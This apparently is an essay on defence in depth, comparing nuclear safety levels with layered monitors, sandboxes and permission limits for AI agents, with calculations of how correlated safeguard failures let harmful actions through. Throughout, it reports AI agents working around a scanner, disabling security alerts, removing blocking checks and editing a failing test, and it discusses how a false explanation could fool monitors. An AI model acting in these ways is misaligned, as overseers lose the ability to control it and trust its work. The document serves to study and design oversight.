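Nuclear engineers adopted defence in depth in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996), which a group of experts wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A water-cooled reactor typically keeps its radioactive material behind four physical barriers: the fuel itself, the cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment. Barriers can break, so the experts describe five levels of protection, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails. The right-hand column gives a rough counterpart for the online shop's coding agent.

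| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Counterpart at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults through cautious design and high quality | Give the agent only the permissions its job needs |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | A monitor flags the edited test |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | An approval gate holds the deletion of live orders |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Staff halt every agent and cut off its access |
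| 5 | Limit the harm outside the plant | Staff restore the orders from a backup and write to customers |

The comparison is weakest on time. Severe reactor accidents usually develop slowly enough for staff to find out what is wrong and restart a failed system. An agent can delete a database table in one action, which leaves no time for level 4.

The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next. The IAEA's experts also say that operators may not keep a plant running without one element of its defences just because the others still work, and that plans for managing a severe accident may not be used to make up for a poor design. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have run its July cybersecurity tests with the monitors for misaligned behaviour switched off, and the shop could not let its agent delete live orders just because the shop has a backup.

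The 1996 report is still in use. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) gives engineers a method for checking that a plant's defences are comprehensive at all five levels. The nuclear industry therefore asks for both depth and completeness, whereas the argument about AI agents is that depth can make completeness unnecessary.

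### The case for several incomplete safeguards

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up (summarised in Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). Reason added that, unlike the holes in real cheese, these open, close and move over time.

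AI developers have taken up the same idea. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's principles: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its statement of 18 November 2026, OpenAI promises "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle" and names four layers:

- model alignment, which means getting the model to behave as its developers intend
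- sandboxing, which confines it to an isolated environment
- blocking safeguards, which stop an action before it happens
- monitoring.

OpenAI's probes, reviewing models and investigating agents all belong to the last of these, however many stages they form.

How much each layer contributes depends on where the model is used. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Once a model has passed a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. Sandboxing then provides less protection, so more depends on the other three layers.

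The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts, also supports layering safeguards because none is reliable alone. The 2025 edition concluded, in a passage that Dung and Mai quote, that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

OpenAI's *strengthening cyber resilience* gives another reason to layer safeguards. The company writes that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely harming defensive work, since defenders and attackers ask for similar things. It therefore combines access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing traffic and monitoring. This is a good argument against demanding that safeguards prevent all harm. But it gives little reason not to oversee every action, because a monitor can read every request without blocking any defenders.

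### Multiplying the misses

Suppose a company has three layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

At the company with ten harmful actions a day, one would get through about every 100 days. Dung and Mai extend the calculation to ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the layers always fail together, the overall failure rate stays at 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

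Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several safeguards at once, such as a false explanation in the agent's notes that convinces every monitor that reads it. Let *m* be the share of harmful actions that each of *n* layers misses, and *b* the share of those misses that comes from one common cause. The share that gets through is then approximately

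*bm* + ((1 − *b*)*m*)ⁿ.

If a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause, the share of harmful actions that gets past all three layers is 0.01 + 0.09³ ≈ 1.1%, and one gets through about every nine days instead of every 100. Even if only one miss in a hundred shares a cause, 0.2% get through, twice as many as if the misses were independent.

Layers can also fail together without a common fault, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. Suppose each of three layers misses 1% of the easier half and 19% of the harder half, an average of 10%. About 0.34% of harmful actions then get past all three, compared with 0.1% if every action were equally hard to recognise. Nearly all of them come from the harder half, where 0.19³ ≈ 0.7% get through.

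This changes which safeguard a company should add next. Take the case where 1.1% of harmful actions get through, mostly because of one common cause. If a fourth layer misses only 1% of harmful actions, but they are exactly the ones the common cause hides, 1.0% still get through. A fourth layer that misses half of all harmful actions, for unrelated reasons, cuts the figure to about 0.5%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend that researchers often favour safety techniques that fail in different conditions over more reliable ones that fail in the same conditions.

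### When every layer has the same gap

So far, every layer has had a chance to stop every action. Let *c* now be the coverage of each layer. If all *n* layers reach the same actions, the share of harmful actions that gets through is

(1 − *c*) + *cm*ⁿ.

If each layer instead misses its own set of actions, unrelated to the others' sets, the share is

(1 − *c*(1 − *m*))ⁿ.

With each layer still missing 10% of the harmful actions it reaches, the results for the company with ten harmful actions a day are:

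| Safeguards | Share that gets through | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| One layer that reaches everything | 10% | 1 day |
| Three layers that reach the same 90% | 10.1% | 1 day |
| Three layers, each with a different, unrelated gap of 10% | 0.7% | 15 days |
| Three layers that reach the same 99% | 1.10% | 9 days |
| Four layers that reach the same 99% | 1.01% | 10 days |
| Three layers that reach the same 99.9% | 0.20% | 50 days |

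Three layers of oversight that cover the same 90% of actions are no better than a single layer that covers every action. The shared gap alone lets through 10% of harmful actions, however many layers are added over the same 90%. At 99% shared coverage, adding a fourth layer barely helps, while extending the three existing layers to 99.9% cuts the number of harmful actions that get through by more than four fifths. Extra layers can therefore make up for incomplete coverage only where the layers leave different actions uncovered.

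A company can stop more harmful actions by planning where the gaps fall than by leaving them to chance. If the three 10% gaps never overlap, at least two layers check every action, and only 0.37% of harmful actions get through.

The calculation assumes that harmful actions are as common inside a gap as outside it. It therefore overstates the risk from a gap on a sealed-off throwaway computer and understates the risk from one that an agent has found and wants to use. In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that openly worked around a scanner through steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards around defence in depth and monitoring whole sequences of actions. An average is a poor guide to the risk from such an agent. If three safeguards have unrelated gaps of 10% each, one action in 1,000 meets none of them, and a persistent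 agent may find that action.

In practice, the gaps in different safeguards tend to overlap, because people put less effort into one safeguard where they trust another. Developers did this when they monitored cybersecurity tests less closely because the tests were supposedly sealed.

### One cause, several failures

The IAEA's experts warned in 1996 that a fire, flood or earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the equipment for dealing with it. This happened at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, when an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Veneau and colleagues, who work for the French plant operator EDF, accept that the accidents raised many questions but hold that they confirmed the merits of defence in depth. EDF has an interest in that conclusion. The accidents are at least strong evidence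 that the number of safeguards is a poor measure of safety when a single event can disable most of them.

Nuclear designers use separation and diversity to protect against common-cause failures. Separation means putting equipment in different places, so that one fire cannot destroy all of it. Diversity means using different kinds of equipment, so that one design mistake cannot disable all of it. Running two copies of an AI monitor in different data centres provides separation but no diversity. A fire in one building would not destroy both copies, but a false explanation that misled one would also mislead the other.

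Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven ways of making AI models safe, mostly through training. They asked whether each would fail under seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in the models' abilities or a tendency to deceive that appears early in training. Three of the methods are easy to combine with current training. In the first, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones. In the second, another AI model gives the ratings, following written rules. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that all three fail under the same five conditions, so a developer that used all of them would still have those five weaknesses.

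AI debate and representation engineering are less similar methods and complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find only one condition that clearly defeats both, in which a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned in a dangerous way elsewhere. But whether debate works in practice remains an open question, and nobody has shown that it works in a leading model.

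Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgments exploratory and uncertain. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems, but they write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. They leave monitoring out of their analysis, though they consider it promising as part of a wider defence because it differs from training. Their results therefore mainly concern the first of OpenAI's four layers. A developer that counted three similar training methods as three layers would greatly overestimate its protection, but the results do not show that training and a network barrier fail together.

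### How one safeguard can hide the decay of another

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, made a different objection in a 1997 article on risk management. If a system has several defences, weakening one has no visible effect, because the others still hold. People under pressure to save money and effort therefore tend to weaken the defences over time. Each shortcut is safe only as long as nobody else has taken one, and the person taking it usually can't know whether anyone has.

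Suppose the company's three layers act one after another, and each catches 90% of what reaches it. Of the day's ten harmful actions, the first layer catches nine, the second 0.9, and the third 0.09, or about one every 11 days. If the first layer broke, staff would notice the second catching nine a day. If the third broke, they would not notice at first, because it rarely catches anything. The lack of catches would become suspicious after about 33 days, since a working layer would have only a 5% chance of going that long without one. Meanwhile, a harmful action would get through about every ten days instead of every 100.

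OpenAI says its blocking safeguards create a related problem by limiting what it can learn about how models would behave without them. A model that no longer tries to reach forbidden systems causes as little damage as one that keeps trying and is always blocked, but the second is much more dangerous if the block fails.

Agents can weaken defences too. OpenAI reports that an agent disabled security alerts because it misread a user's request not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts. In OpenAI's tests, other models removed checks that blocked their progress, much as the shop's agent changed the failing test. Rasmussen wrote about people who take shortcuts to get their work done, and an agent whose training rewards finished tasks may have a similar incentive.

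It helps to test each layer regularly and by itself. The IAEA's experts ask for safety systems that operators can test without major disturbance to the plant. OpenAI has teams of its models try to escape from their isolated environments or reach the internet, according to EconoTimes. A team that succeeds exposes a hole in the sandbox, even if a monitor would have raised the alarm. A company can also test a monitor separately by giving it recordings of harmful actions that the sandbox would normally have stopped.

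### Safeguards that need no judgment

Much of the worry about common causes concerns safeguards that have to recognise harm. A well-written false explanation might convince the agent, the monitor and a tired reviewer that deleting the shop's duplicate orders is safe. But if the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything, the deletion fails whatever they believe. Limits on network access work the same way, blocking a connection whatever the agent's purpose.

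These limits also have weaknesses, mainly mistakes in how people set them up. Such mistakes differ from a monitor's errors of judgment, so each kind of safeguard can work where the other fails. At OpenAI, isolation failed in both the Hugging Face incident and the training run of September 2026, but monitors for misaligned behaviour were running to catch it only in September. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, EconoTimes reports. Two incidents cannot establish a failure rate, but they fit the argument that depth helps only where more than one safeguard is present.

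*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November 2026 that combines depth with a form of completeness. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor determines that a job should stop, it signals Control Room, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, OpenAI's software refuses all requests.

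This is close to complete mediation, the rule that every access needs a permission check. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research jobs are scattered and change often, while all their requests pass through a few common routes. Researchers don't have to remember to add the check when they set up a new kind of job. OpenAI also refuses all requests when Control Room fails, which follows the nuclear rule against running with an element missing.

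But Control Room cannot detect harm. It keeps authorising a registered job until a monitor or a person orders it to stop, so both fail when a monitor makes a mistake. At the pace of a typical turn in Claude Code, with ten actions in about 45 seconds, an agent could also take eight more actions in the 35 seconds before its output stopped.

Plants that guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage have the same dependence. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around such material are not independent, because they only detect or delay an intruder and all rely on somebody to respond. Similarly, an AI developer may have several monitors whose alarms all go to the same few people. If those people are asleep or have learned to dismiss alarms, all the monitors fail at once.

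Supporters of layered safeguards can also reply that a monitor covering every action is still only one layer. If it misses 10% of harmful actions, it lets through one a day at the example company. Three incomplete layers with unrelated gaps let through one every 15 days. A company that could keep the gaps unrelated would therefore do worse by spending its whole budget on extending one monitor to cover every action.

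### Cost

Three monitors use about three times as much computing power as one. If each added the roughly 20% that eWeek reports for OpenAI's monitoring, together they would add about 60%. The extra reviewers may cost more than the extra computing power. If each monitor can raise an alarm alone and wrongly flags a different 0.1% of harmless actions, the company gets about 3,000 false alarms a day and needs 63 reviewers instead of 21.

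A company with three monitors could require two of them to flag an action before anyone reviews it. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, this cuts false alarms to about three a day but raises the share of harmful actions that get through from 0.1% to 2.8%. Adding monitors therefore makes a company choose between more work for its reviewers and less of the extra safety the monitors could provide.

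Permission limits create no alarms to investigate, but they prevent the agent from doing some work. At the shop, the developer would have to delete the duplicate orders herself, which takes a few minutes but also makes her look at them.

Extending coverage is cheap for agents the company already knows about, since it can connect them to the existing monitor. Covering the last few actions can cost much more, because somebody has to find the unlisted agents and settle what the company is allowed to read. A company may reasonably decide that the money is better spent on another kind of safeguard, such as a network barrier that also stops agents it has not found.

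### Proof

A claim of complete coverage is easy to disprove, since one unmonitored action is enough. A company can support such a claim with an independent count of its agents' requests. A claim of defence in depth is much harder to support, because the company has to show how often its safeguards fail together.

When several levels of defence are independent, each needs only moderate reliability, as the IAEA's experts note, so engineers can observe its failures and estimate the failure rate from experience. An AI developer with three independent layers could plant 300 harmful actions for each, see about 30 misses per layer, and multiply the miss rates. Without independence, it would have to test all three layers together. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of harmful actions get through, it would need to plant about 3,000 and have none get past all three. Even then, the test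 would reveal little about a common cause of failure that nobody had thought to include.

A smaller test can at least show whether two monitors tend to miss the same actions. If each misses 30 of the same 300 planted actions, and their misses are independent, they would both miss about three. If they both miss 15, the company should not multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss an action.

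The IAEA's experts say that common causes of failure and software reliability are difficult to quantify, and they want designers to limit the influence of such factors from the start. AI developers are behind the nuclear industry on this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

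Outside testers may soon provide better evidence. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo's work is more relevant to defence in depth because it examines whether monitoring still works when alignment has failed, whereas separate results for the two layers cannot show how often both fail together.

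### Decision drift

Complete coverage has an advantage when the decisive choice shifts from one action to another. A monitor that reads every action still receives the edited test, the note in shared memory and the subagent's deletion. It may fail to interpret them, as Sun and colleagues found with their monitors, but a better monitor can search the record later.

Layered safeguards can all miss the same decision if people placed them using the same list of important decisions. Suppose the shop protects the release of new code with a monitor, an approval gate and a second reviewer. The edit to the failing test happens earlier, so none of the three reaches it. In the formula, this kind of drift reduces every layer's coverage together. If shared coverage falls from 99% to 94%, the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 1.1% to 6.1%, even though each layer still catches the same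 proportion of those it reaches. If the layers' gaps were unrelated, the same loss of coverage would raise that share only from 0.13% to 0.37%.

Safeguards therefore cope better with drift if they don't depend on predicting where the decision will be made. A network gateway works whichever agent makes the connection. A cap on total refunds holds whether the rule behind them came from a person, an agent or a note. A backup kept out of the agents' reach can restore the shop's orders even if an unlisted subagent deleted them. These safeguards still leave gaps, such as refunds spread thinly enough to stay under the cap.
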